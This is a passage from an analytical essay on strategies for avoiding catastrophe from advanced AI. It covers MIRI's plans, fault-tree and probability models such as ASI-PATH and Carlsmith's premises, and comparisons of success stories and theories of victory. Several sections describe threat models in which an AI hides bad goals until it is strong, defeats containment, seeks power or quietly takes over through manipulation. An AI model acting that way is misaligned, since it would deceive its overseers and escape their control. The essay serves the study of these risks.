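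Yudkowsky separates six dimensions: trustworthy command, the ability to keep research secret, operational security, commitment to the common good, a mindset suited to alignment, and resources. For most, he describes token, improving, adequate and sometimes excellent performance. On security, a project makes a token effort if random people can't wander through the building. It is improving if "your little brother" can't steal its work, and adequate if a major government couldn't quietly steal it without unusual effort. An adequate project also screens its staff as governments do for security clearances, and keeps its AGI code in a guarded server room disconnected from outside networks.

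An inspector could check most of that, as well as parts of trustworthy command. One sign of improvement in command is a contract that gives control of the technology to researchers who understand the alignment problem rather than to the board. Adequacy also requires the board to accept that the technical leaders may have prepared to erase the disks in case the board suddenly tries to release the AI to everyone. An inspector could ask about this, but might not get an honest answer.

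Yudkowsky also argues that a very secure developer can't make up for a careless partner. If a project with adequate secrecy merges with one whose secrecy is only improving, theenlarged project's secrecy also counts as only improving, because the secretive part is now a closed group inside a leaky organisation.

The levels depend on a particular scenario. Yudkowsky expected a project to spend at least a year with an AGI that could destroy the world if somebody removed its safeguards, before the project could align it well enough to prevent others from destroying the world. A leak during that time would probably be fatal, so the project needs strong security and a long lead. Someone who expects this interval to last a month, or doesn't expect it at all, should set different levels. Yudkowsky puts the lead at more than one year in his summary, but at two years in his description of adequate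 resources.

The method works worst on the alignment mindset, which Yudkowsky considered the hardest dimension to improve. Some of it can be checked, such as whether the project has written down its assumptions about alignment and monitors whether they are true. But an adequate project also needs a technical leader with the ability to invent new safety measures and the power to enforce them, and Yudkowsky thought that people without the right mindset could not recognise it in others. He wrote that starting such a project "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares" (then MIRI's executive director), though he allowed that Paul Christiano might also do. Outsiders can't use that as a test unless they already trust Yudkowsky's judgement.

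### From new designs to an international halt

MIRI chose to work on the link about designs, which in practice meant looking for a new way to build AI. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described a search for alternatives to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks through many small corrections. The alternatives were meant to be transparent and alignable from the start. The wider aim was to reduce confusion about basic concepts such as "optimization", so that developers could eventually understand the alignment problem clearly.

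MIRI also decided to keep most results private by default and to leave outreach to others. Soares thought that publishing might speed up dangerous AI, that researchers were freer to think in private, and that plenty of people were already doing outreach. He accepted that keeping results private would mean less scientific feedback for MIRI.

The link requires leading developers to change course, but MIRI's research aimed to improve its own understanding. Soares expected clear ideas to spread quickly once they existed, as when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell turned Michael Faraday's long notebooks into a few equations that others could use. But MIRI wasn't trying to match existing methods on speed or ease of use, so developers in a race might have understood the new designs and still not used them. MIRI might have noticed this gap if it had backchained one step further and asked what would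 make developers adopt a safer design.

In 2018, Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research "to die soon". Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* quoted him as saying that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. It was also moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. A lack of money was probably not the main obstacle, since MIRI's yearly spending had risen from about $1.9 million in 2017 to more than $7.4 million.

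Soares didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Each would affect the chain differently. If MIRI executed the research badly, another group could try the same research. If the subject is too hard, the whole AGI route becomes less likely. If the theory was flawed, a different theory might still lead to designs that people can align. MIRI said that many people, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory.

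MIRI had turned to policy by 2023, and announced the change in a strategy update in early 2024. It put its hopes in an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, supported by public communication, with research a lower priority. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of its staff expected, and the public and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings about extinction. MIRI still thought that policy was very unlikely to work, but wrote that "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed". It had reasoned in much the same way in 2017, but with different estimates.

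The new route also puts a halt first, to give people time to solve alignment, whereas in the 2017 route aligned AGI came first and gave humanity a stable period. Yudkowsky and Soares went further and argued that people should enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment, for example by "uploading" human minds into computers. At least one staff member disagreed with the turn to policy. She thought MIRI was better at research and would achieve more in the next few years by influencing AI companies and building a scientific consensus than by hoping for substantial regulation.

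*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) works out the new position in more detail. Barnett and Scher wrote it for MIRI's technical governance team, not for MIRI as a whole. They describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, rate each scenario on the major risks, and list about 400 research questions. One of the risks is lock-in, which means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a worldwide dictatorship.

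| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
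| Threat of Sabotage | Rival countries slow each other down by threatening to sabotage AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher favour the halt and call the other three scenarios reckless. Their ratings are judgements and seem to describe how risky each scenario would be if it happened, which is a different question from the one MIRI asked in 2017. A halt can have the lowest risks in the table and still be the least likely of the four, and they list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks. They say they focus on it because of both how likely the scenarios are and how much they think work on each would help, but they don't give probabilities.

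They also call the halt "not a complete strategy". It might last for decades, and would end once people had justified confidence that developing advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. They mostly defer the question of what to do in the meantime, though they suggest that it might involve a single international project. When they ask what precautions such a project would need, they cite Yudkowsky's six dimensions, so their model still includes the adequate project, but it now comes after the halt. In 2017, Yudkowsky called a single global project with ten or more extra years for alignment "unrealistic", and advised people not to try to create one because the attempt would probably produce a more dangerous competitor.

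A "halt", like an "adequate project", is vague until its conditions are spelled out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) does much of this by working out what a halt would take. If the United States stopped alone, it might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so both countries have to join and then bring in or restrain everyone else. Since the two countries don't trust each other, they have to be able to verify compliance, which means finding and monitoring AI chips. The draft agreement prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. It also bans clusters larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

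The authors think these rules would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them today, but that advances in AI could weaken them. They admit the political will doesn't exist yet. In 2026, MIRI's *Technical Governance* page still described trying to secure a halt as the organisation's current focus.

### Whether the model or the method failed

The clearest failure was that one of MIRI's research programmes could not produce alignable designs quickly enough. This did not show that the AGI route can do without such designs, and MIRI never concluded that it could. The larger change was to MIRI's view that ending the acute risk period requires a new technology. MIRI now hopes that governments can gain time through an agreement. The old view could still hold if chip monitoring counts as a risk-mitigating technology, but AGI would then no longer be the most likely source of that technology.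 Nobody has yet achieved a halt, so events have not shown that the new route is better than the old one.

The links furthest from the present have lasted best. MIRI still wants to end the acute risk period and give humanity time before it makes irreversible decisions. These links may have lasted only because they are so general that few events could count against them.

The history does show two weaknesses in backchaining as MIRI practised it. First, the likeliest route to success may depend on a step that nobody knows how to achieve, in which case a less likely route may be the better one to work on. Second, following a single path gives people no signal for when to leave it. MIRI knew about other paths in 2017 but didn't say what evidence would make it switch. It's hard to know whether this did much harm, because the public's reaction in 2023 surprised MIRI, and an agreement may really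 have looked hopeless six years earlier.

Writing down the chain of conditions made it possible to see which condition the research served, and to revise the plan without giving up the goal. We can't tell from one case whether MIRI would have done worse without it. Yudkowsky and Soares still thought explicit plans were worth having after their own programme had failed. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, wrote up their challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans for advanced AI, with branches for any crucial uncertainties.

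Barnett and Scher's work comes closer to a branching plan than the 2017 chain did. They sketch how the world could move from one scenario to another, and list the assumptions that would change their plans if wrong, including that a long halt is politically feasible and that alignment is hard. But a branching plan also needs to specify what evidence should move people to a different branch. They leave open the research question of how the leaders of the American national project could recognise that their strategy had become too dangerous.

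## How conditions combine and what probabilities add

A list of conditions, such as MIRI's chain, gives little guidance until the reader knows which conditions are all required and which are alternatives. Success requires every condition joined by AND, but at least one of those joined by OR. A campfire needs fuel AND oxygen AND heat, but any source of heat will do.

A success model becomes a failure model when you swap the ANDs and ORs and replace every condition with its opposite. The fire fails if the camper lacks fuel OR oxygen OR heat, but the camper lacks heat only if there are no matches AND no lighter AND no magnifying glass. Engineers draw a failure model as a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine to cause an accident. The same changes turn a fault tree back into a success model.

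Engineers use fault trees to estimate probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that engineers also use them to find "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident. Wet wood is one by itself, but losing the matches isn't if the camper also has a lighter.

A fault tree is a kind of threat model, so inverting it gives only the conditions for avoiding one catastrophe. Meeting those conditions may still fall well short of a good outcome.

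### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for one kind of disaster. People build a "seed" AI that can improve itself, it becomes superintelligent, and it gains enough power to dominate the world and then uses that power to cause a catastrophe. Their model, ASI-PATH, puts six conditions under AND gates:

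- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Somebody builds a seed AI.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Humans fail to give it safe goals.
- It doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
- Nobody deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

Blocking any one of the six conditions prevents this catastrophe, so inverting the model gives six ways to stay safe, joined by OR. Nobody can change whether superintelligence is physically possible, though, and each of the other five conditions may be very hard to block. Never building a seed AI also counts as safe here, regardless of what humanity loses by it. To model a good outcome instead, Barrett and Baum suggest replacing "unsafe" actions with "safe" ones near the top of the tree. Success then requires a superintelligence to gain power AND act safely, which is much more restrictive than avoiding the catastrophe.

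Lower in the tree, Barrett and Baum weren't sure which gates to use, so they marked them "AND/OR?" and suggested giving a probability to each possibility. For example, developers could try to make an AI's goals safe before it starts improving itself, or while it does so. If either set of measures is enough on its own, goal safety fails only when both fail. If both are needed, it fails when either does. If each set has a 50 percent chance of failing, independently of the other, goal safety fails with probability 25 percent in the first case and 75 percent in the second. AND and OR are easy to confuse even without such doubts. Barrett and Baum's own explanation of how containment fails joins two failures with "or" in one sentence and with "and" in the next.

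The 2016 paper contains no probabilities. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017), Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy added some to represent a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They gave three of the six conditions a probability of 1, because the dispute didn't concern them, and assigned probabilities to the other three based on each man's published arguments.

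Bostrom thinks an AI with bad goals may hide them until it is strong, while Goertzel expects it to give itself away first, so the probability that containment fails is 0.6 on Bostrom's view and 0.5 on Goertzel's. Bostrom also thinks it is much harder to give an AI goals that humans would want, so the probability of failing to do this is 0.9 on his view and 0.4 on Goertzel's. He expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, whereas Goertzel thinks superintelligent minds may converge on shared values, so the probability that bad goals persist is 0.95 on Bostrom's view and 0.5 on Goertzel's. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a chance of catastrophe of about 0.51 for Bostrom (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95) and 0.1 for Goertzel (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). Baum and colleagues got 0.25 by weighting the arguments according to how plausible they found them.

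They warned that they had chosen the numbers with little effort, that both men could be wrong, and that 0.25 was probably too high, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. The figure is therefore almost useless as an estimate of the real risk. The breakdown is more useful because it shows where the two men disagree. The fivefold gap between them is the product of three ratios: 1.2 for containment, 2.25 for human success with goals, and 1.9 for the AI's own goals. On these figures, discussing goals first would do more to narrow the dispute than starting with containment.

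Baum and colleagues hoped others would survey more experts and refine the numbers. Nine years later, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk were still difficult to use directly for choosing between safeguards or setting risk thresholds.

### How structure can reverse priorities

An invented example shows why the gates matter so much. Suppose alignment works with probability 0.6, governments and companies coordinate with probability 0.4, and a safety-minded project leads the field with probability 0.3. Suppose also that the three are independent, so learning whether one holds doesn't change the probabilities of the others.

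If success needs all three, its probability is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.072, or 7.2 percent.

Now suppose success needs alignment plus either coordination or a safe leader. Both alternatives fail with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so at least one holds with probability 0.58. Success then has probability 0.6 × 0.58 = 0.348.

A donor can raise one of the three probabilities by 0.1, and each option costs the same.

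| What the donor raises | If success needs all three | If success needs alignment plus either of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 7.2% | 0.6 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 34.8% |
| Alignment, to 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 8.4% | 0.7 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 40.6% |
| Coordination, to 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 9.0% | 0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 39.0% |
| Safe leader, to 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 9.6% | 0.6 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 38.4% |

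If success needs all three conditions, the donor should support the safe leader. Raising one condition's probability by 0.1 raises the chance of success by 0.1 times the product of the other two probabilities, and that product is largest for the least likely condition, which is the safe leader. If success needs alignment plus either of the others, the ranking of the three reverses, because alignment is the only condition without a substitute and a safe leader helps only in worlds where coordination fails.

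So two people can agree on every probability and still give opposite advice because they disagree about whether certain conditions are all required. It also seems a mistake to argue at length over whether alignment has a 60 or a 70 percent chance before settling how the conditions combine, which here changes the answer by a factor of almost five.

Costs could change the advice again. In the right-hand column, raising alignment gains 5.8 percentage points and raising coordination gains 4.2, so raising coordination would gain more per dollar if raising alignment cost more than about 1.4 times as much.

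### The three pillars

Real conditions are often partly met, which neither AND nor OR represents well. The informal "three pillars" model of how humanity might avoid catastrophe from AGI is meant to allow for this. Its pillars are technical alignment, cautious decisions about deployment, and coordination between the developers who could deploy AGI. In the model, humanity survives if the pillars' scores add up to at least 100, whether from 33, 33 and 34 or from 90 on one pillar and 5 on each of the others.

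Strength in one pillar can therefore make up for weakness in another. In one of the model's scenarios, almost nobody works on the right technical problem, and the American and Chinese governments fail to reach an agreement. But both governments are so frightened of AGI that neither deploys it for 50 years, until emulated human minds solve alignment. In another scenario, good technical work isn't enough to make up for a lack of coordination. Google DeepMind is close to an aligned AGI, but it hears a false report that Microsoft is about to release its own AGI, so it deploys too early and everyone dies.

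The model requires at least a little success on every pillar (a logical AND) and allows trade-offs between pillars only beyond that minimum. For example, even a cheap and complete solution to alignment is useless if developers don't adopt it.

This implies different priorities from multiplying probabilities. If the pillars score 60, 25 and 10, humanity is 5 points short of the 100 it needs, and any pillar can supply them. The best pillar to work on is therefore the one where points are easiest to gain, which may not be the weakest. If the total is only 40, a gain of 10 points achieves nothing unless other people supply the remaining 50.

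The scoring is the weakest part of the model, since nobody knows how to measure a point. The pillars also overlap. A tool that could reliably reveal what an AI is thinking might be worth 60 points for alignment, but it would also show developers which systems were unsafe, which would make cautious deployment much easier. People may also have longer to reach 100 if earlier AI systems help with alignment research or make a takeover harder.

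The model also assumes that deploying an unaligned AGI would almost certainly kill everyone. If people could contain the first few generations of unaligned AGI, cybersecurity and the ability to detect power-seeking AI would deserve more prominence in the model. The model covers only survival, so someone aiming at viatopia would need more pillars.

### Conditions that rise and fall together

The donor's calculation ignored correlations such as the overlap between pillars. A society competent enough to coordinate is probably also better at alignment.

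Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the competent one, the probabilities are 0.9 for alignment, 0.7 for coordination and 0.5 for a safe leader. In the incompetent one, they are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. If success needs all three, its probability is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315 in the competent world and 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.003 in the incompetent one. The average of the two is 15.9 percent, more than twice the 7.2 percent we got by assuming independence.

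Correlation helps when success needs everything at once, because the good luck arrives together. It hurts when people rely on backups, because the bad luck also arrives together. At least one of coordination and a safe leader holds with probability 0.85 in the competent world and 0.19 in the incompetent one. The average is 0.52, down from 0.58. (Success through alignment plus either of them still rises, to about 41 percent, because alignment tends to work in the same world as its partners.)

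One condition can also make another less likely. For example, an agreement to share AI technology might eliminate any project's lead. If coordination and a safe leader could never occur together, a model that required both of them as well as alignment would give a probability of zero, however likely each condition was separately. The model that requires alignment and either of the other two would give 0.6 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 42 percent.

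### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) accounted for correlation between premises by estimating the probability of each one assuming all the earlier ones were true. These conditional probabilities can be multiplied whether or not the premises are independent. The report concerns catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.

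| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
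| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent and thought of adding a point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises. In a note from May 2022, he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. The note gives only the new total. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15 percent of its value, for example from 65 to 75 percent or from 40 to 46, would be enough to double the product.

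Carlsmith acknowledged that the result was unstable. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

The breakdown lets readers replace one number at a time. Someone who is now certain that people will be able to build these systems by 2070 can change the 65 percent to 100, which raises the product to 7.9 percent. But that person should also reconsider the later premises, because if the systems arrive early, people will have had less time to learn how to align them.

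### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky named an objection to estimates of this kind in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who had broken Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and concluded that Trump was very unlikely to win. Trump's win alone doesn't prove that Silver's estimate was unreasonable, but Yudkowsky thought the method was at fault.

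People don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding. If Trump has already won many primaries, he must be a stronger candidate than he seemed, and his chances at the convention are better too. The same worry applies to Carlsmith's fifth premise, which he gives a probability of 40 percent. If AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, people have probably missed or mishandled many warnings, so 40 percent may be too low.

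People also hesitate to give any stage a very high probability. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that prediction markets in late March 2016 gave Trump a 75 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implied roughly an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 percent chance of then getting through the convention, and the second figure might have sounded overconfident to anyone who hadn't seen the market. With many stages, this caution can make an estimate far too low. If ten stages each have a 95 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 60 percent, but a forecaster who never goes above 80 percent for any stage would put it at 11 percent at most.

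The last problem is treating a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. Soares has made similar criticisms of multi-stage estimates.

Carlsmith's report had already addressed all three complaints. He agreed that catastrophe could happen without every premise being true, which makes his product a lower bound, though he said he would worry much less if any premise were false. To test for the other biases, he restated the argument with three premises and got 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.2, or about 5 percent again. He also estimated the chance that things would be fine at about 95 percent. This is weak evidence, as he admitted, because he had grown used to the original numbers and had tried to keep all the versions consistent. His better reply was that using few premises can make it easy to overlook how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do require many conditions.

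That reply seems right. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid when every stage is necessary, so critics have to show which number is too low or which stage is optional. The fallacy would make Carlsmith too optimistic, because he multiplied the conditions for a catastrophe, but it would make someone who multiplies a long list of conditions for success too pessimistic.

Success models with many alternative routes can lead to the reverse mistake, overestimating the overall chance of success, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses. Suppose ten independent routes each have a 3 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 26 percent. Someone who gives each route 10 percent, because they feel no serious proposal deserves less, will get 65 percent instead.

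### An attempt to map the whole debate

The Modelling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project had a much broader aim than Carlsmith's. It built on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's 2019 diagram of disagreements about AI. In 2021, its team began publishing a map of how the main hypotheses in the debate bear on one another. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), covers the routes to human-level AI, the speed of later progress, whether trained systems develop goals of their own, the effects of safety research and how people might lose control. An arrow on the map means that learning about one item should change one's estimate of another, so the map can represent correlations that a plain list of conditions leaves out.

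The team built the map in software that could take probabilities, and planned to get them from experts. But *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post from the project, explains that experts disagreed about what some of the central terms meant. Averaging two people's probabilities isn't very informative if they define the terms differently. The team therefore developed a method in which experts sort cards with AI terms into groups and explain their choices. When the post appeared, the team had tried this only internally.

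*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a later, smaller model that does include numbers. It is an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, with estimates from researchers who had reviewed his report. The median reviewer's figures implied a 9.15 percent chance of catastrophe. In a distribution the team fitted to the reviewers' answers, a tenth of experts would put the chance above 17 percent and a twentieth above 27 percent. The model gave no result for a few reviewers because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the question.

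The team thought the experts disagreed too much for any single combined probability to be a credible basis for decisions. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) points out that policymakers don't have to ask experts for probabilities at all, and promotes other ways to handle the uncertainty.

The third complaint about multi-stage estimates in practice is that a model may miss scenarios that don't fit its stages. A commenter on *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* described a later workshop on the model, where participants considered an AI that takes over quietly through manipulation and economic pressure, and another that gains power by entirely legitimate means. A trillion dollars of damage is an unnatural intermediate stage in these scenarios, so a model that requires it may leave them out.

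*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a student thesis on automating this kind of work, attributes MTAIR's limits to the labour involved. It estimates 200 to 400 hours of expert time per argument, and adds that the models were hard to update and needed specialist software. This explanation is plausible, although the chapter misreports Carlsmith's six probabilities and so isn't very reliable. The experts' disagreement over terms looks like the deeper problem, because faster modelling wouldn't resolve it.

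The MTAIR team had a good precedent for persisting. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades about what to do with old oil platforms off the Californian coast. After a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan. However, they all knew what an oil platform was, while people debating advanced AI may not share an understanding of what it will be.

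### When meeting another condition makes things worse

If a model contains only AND and OR, meeting one more condition can never make success less likely, as long as the others stay the same. This is a dangerous assumption, as the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 with their theorem of the second best. When an economy can't meet one of the conditions for its best outcome, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy, and meeting more of them can make things worse.

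For example, suppose a polluting monopoly can sell *Q* units at a price of 100 − *Q* dollars each. Each unit costs $20 to make and causes $40 of pollution damage that nobody is charged for. An ideal economy would have both competition and a tax on the pollution. It would produce 40 units, the quantity at which the price equals the full cost of $60 per unit.

The monopolist ignores the pollution and chooses *Q* to maximise its profit, (100 − *Q* − 20) × *Q*. Profit is also highest at 40 units, so the monopolist's restriction of output to raise the price happens to offset exactly its disregard for the pollution. Suppose the government breaks up the monopoly but can't tax the pollution. Competition pushes the price down to $20 and output up to 80 units. The net benefit to society, counting the harm, is 40*Q* − *Q*²/2, which falls from $800 at 40 units to zero at 80, even though the economy now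 meets one more of the ideal conditions.

Baum and colleagues describe something similar for AI. Confining an AI, for instance by cutting it off from the internet, makes it easier to contain but may also prevent it from learning what humans value, which makes unsafe goals more likely. On the figures they assign to Goertzel, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10 percent. If strict confinement lowered the chance that containment fails from 0.5 to 0.4 but raised the chance that humans fail to give the AI safe goals from 0.4 to 0.6, the total would rise to 12 percent. Whether confinement is the right choice may therefore depend on whether developers can give the confined AI a rich record of human decisions and ethical thought to learn from.

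The theorem implies that partial progress isn't guaranteed to help, not that it usually backfires. In the earlier example, the donor who supported a safe leader was relying on the probability of coordination staying at 0.4. Suppose the leader gets ahead through secrecy, which alarms its rivals and cuts that probability to 0.2. If success needs all three conditions, its probability is then 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 4.8 percent, and the donor would have done better not to donate.

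## Comparing several routes to a good outcome

A model that contains only one route to a good outcome can't show how that route conflicts with others. For example, one route relies on a safety-conscious developer taking the lead and another relies on an international agreement, but a developer that gains its lead through secrecy can wreck the agreement. A model with one route also leaves people without a fallback if that route fails, as MIRI found when its research stalled. The best route may also depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as how hard alignment is.

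People have published several comparisons of routes to a good outcome since 2019. They compare different routes on different criteria, and these choices affect which routes look promising.

### Success stories and what they demand

An early comparison from 2019 lists five "success stories", scenarios in which a line of safety research contributes to a good outcome. The list was meant to clarify researchers' aims, because they often said they wanted to build "safe and efficient AIs" but didn't always mean the same thing.

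- **Sovereign singleton:** a superhuman AI takes over the world and runs it according to some specification of human values.
- **Pivotal tool:** an AI performs one limited but decisive act, then waits for instructions. MIRI's minimal aligned AGI is close to this.
- **Corrigible contender:** an AI with no long-term aims of its own follows its users' short-term wishes, and competes with other AIs for resources and influence.
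- **Interim quality-of-life improver:** world powers limit AI to give safety researchers more time, and fairly safe, limited systems cure diseases in the meantime.
- **Research assistant:** a project that is slightly ahead uses AI to speed up its own research and so extends its lead.

| Success story | Difficulty of the safety problem | Reliance on humans being safe | Lead needed over rival AIs | Can safety cost some capability? | Strong global coordination? |
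|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign singleton | Very high | Low | High | Yes | No |
| Pivotal tool | Medium | High | High | Yes | No |
| Corrigible contender | High | High | None | No | No |
| Interim improver | Low | Medium | None | Yes | Yes |
| Research assistant | Low | Medium | Low | Some | No |

No story is easy in every column. The corrigible contender needs neither a lead nor an agreement, but it has to keep up with unaligned rivals, so its developers can't give up much capability for safety. It is also the only one of the five that many people would have access to, so more people could misuse it. The research assistant looks easiest mainly because its story is incomplete. It prepares for one of the other stories, whose difficulties would still have to be overcome.

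The entries are one person's judgements, and readers disputed some of them. The author credited the interim improver to Rohin Shah, who replied that global coordination was "more of a free variable" in it. The world may not need much coordination if safe AI is about as capable as unsafe AI, but it will need a lot if anyone can easily build powerful unaligned AI. The "yes" in the last column should therefore be "it depends". Otherwise, someone who thinks strong coordination is hopeless would dismiss the whole story. Another reader asked whether "humans being safe" meant that people reason well about values or that no bad actors get hold of the AI. These are different problems and need separate columns.

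Another objection was that alignment research was at such an early stage that most technical work could help with most of the stories. A partial answer is that work on safe "oracles", AIs that only answer questions, seems to be motivated mainly by the pivotal tool story. A researcher who finds that story implausible therefore has a reason to work on something else.

### What would help on each route

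A 2022 comparison describes six scenarios, grouped by whether alignment is hard. In two of them, alignment may be no great problem, either because a simple mechanism works or because the first advanced AI happens to do roughly what its operators intend. If alignment is hard, people might still succeed together through many overlapping safeguards, regulation after an accident, or an agreement led by the United States and China. In the remaining scenario, one government might use an "Apollo Project" for AI to gain a large enough lead to spend time on safety and persuade other countries to stop.

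In the accident scenario, a trading firm's AI causes a stock market crash that wipes out hundreds of millions of jobs. The public outcry leads to strict regulation, and alignment researchers gain time and money. One commenter doubted that governments would respond this sensibly. Governments might just be angry with the country responsible, or fix the particular fault. New rules might also restrict how people use AI but not how companies develop it, and an accident in finance wouldn't by itself stop anyone from training larger language models.

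The paper also lists the most important "catalysts" for each scenario, which are laws, technical methods and social changes that would make it more likely. Red teams, who look for faults by attacking a system, are listed for three of the six scenarios, and no catalyst is listed for more. Benchmarks, auditing firms, security clearances, domestic laws, international treaties and diplomacy are each listed for two. A catalyst missing from a scenario's list might still help a little, but the lists suggest that few measures matter a great deal in every scenario.

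Two other readers pointed out gaps in the columns. One noted that the easy-alignment scenario leaves out what happens if criminals or dictators build the first aligned system, or if well-meaning people build it and have no idea what to do with it. The authors agreed and said they had wanted to keep the article short. The other reader asked how stable the six outcomes would be. One of the authors answered that no realistic scenario felt more stable than the present situation with nuclear weapons, which was "not very reassuring".

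### Three theories of victory

That would not be a victory by the standard Katzke and Bullock set in their work for Convergence Analysis, since they don't count nuclear deterrence as existential security. They compare three theories of victory, judging each by their criteria for an end state and by whether its strategy is plausible and gives people guidance on what to do.

The first theory is a moratorium, in which countries agree to stop AI development beyond some threshold. If it worked, it would remove the danger, and humanity could lift the moratorium later. Its main weakness is enforcement, because countries have a strong reason to cheat if they fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage.

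An "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system or an agency equipped with one, would solve that problem by preventing everyone else from building advanced AI. The first developer could set it up alone, or several developers could do so together. But a mistake in its construction might be permanent, and Katzke and Bullock admit that the theory doesn't settle who should build it or how it would represent humanity's interests. The economist Samuel Hammond has proposed a "bounded" leviathan that people could still control, but malicious or unwise people might then gain control of it.

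Katzke and Bullock propose a rule for choosing between these two. A leviathan isn't worth it, they write, if the first advanced system is more likely to have bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a leviathan. This compares the wrong things. Suppose the first system has a 40 percent chance of bad goals and a moratorium has a 30 percent chance of succeeding. The rule rejects the leviathan, because 40 is more than 30. But the leviathan has a 60 percent chance of having acceptable goals, which is twice the moratorium's chance of success. The moratorium could still be the better choice if things might go well even after it failed. On these numbers, the chance of that would have to be above 43 percent, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.43 is about 0.6. (This ignores the risk that a leviathan with acceptable goals locks in a mediocre future, which would make the moratorium look better.)

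The last theory is defensive acceleration, a term coined by Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Governments and technologists would speed up technologies that protect people, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity, so that defence stays ahead of attack. For-profit companies won't reliably do this without government incentives, and it is often hard to tell beforehand whether a technology will help attackers or defenders more. If the strategy also requires other countries to slow down offensive AI, it faces the same coordination problem as a moratorium. Katzke and Bullock suspect that defensive acceleration would work better alongside another theory than alone.

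### What the nuclear comparison shows

In the 1940s, people proposed close equivalents of the moratorium and the leviathan for nuclear weapons. The physicist Niels Bohr tried to head off an arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. He interested President Roosevelt, but a meeting with Winston Churchill went badly and the attempt failed. Albert Einstein called for a world government. Edward Teller, later known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, also called for one at one point.

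The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested in 1945 that the United States could use its temporary nuclear monopoly to force other countries to disarm or join a close alliance. He thought "if one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief". Einstein rejected preventive war, partly because even the easiest victory would require a ground invasion of Europe and Asia and leave Western Europe in ruins.

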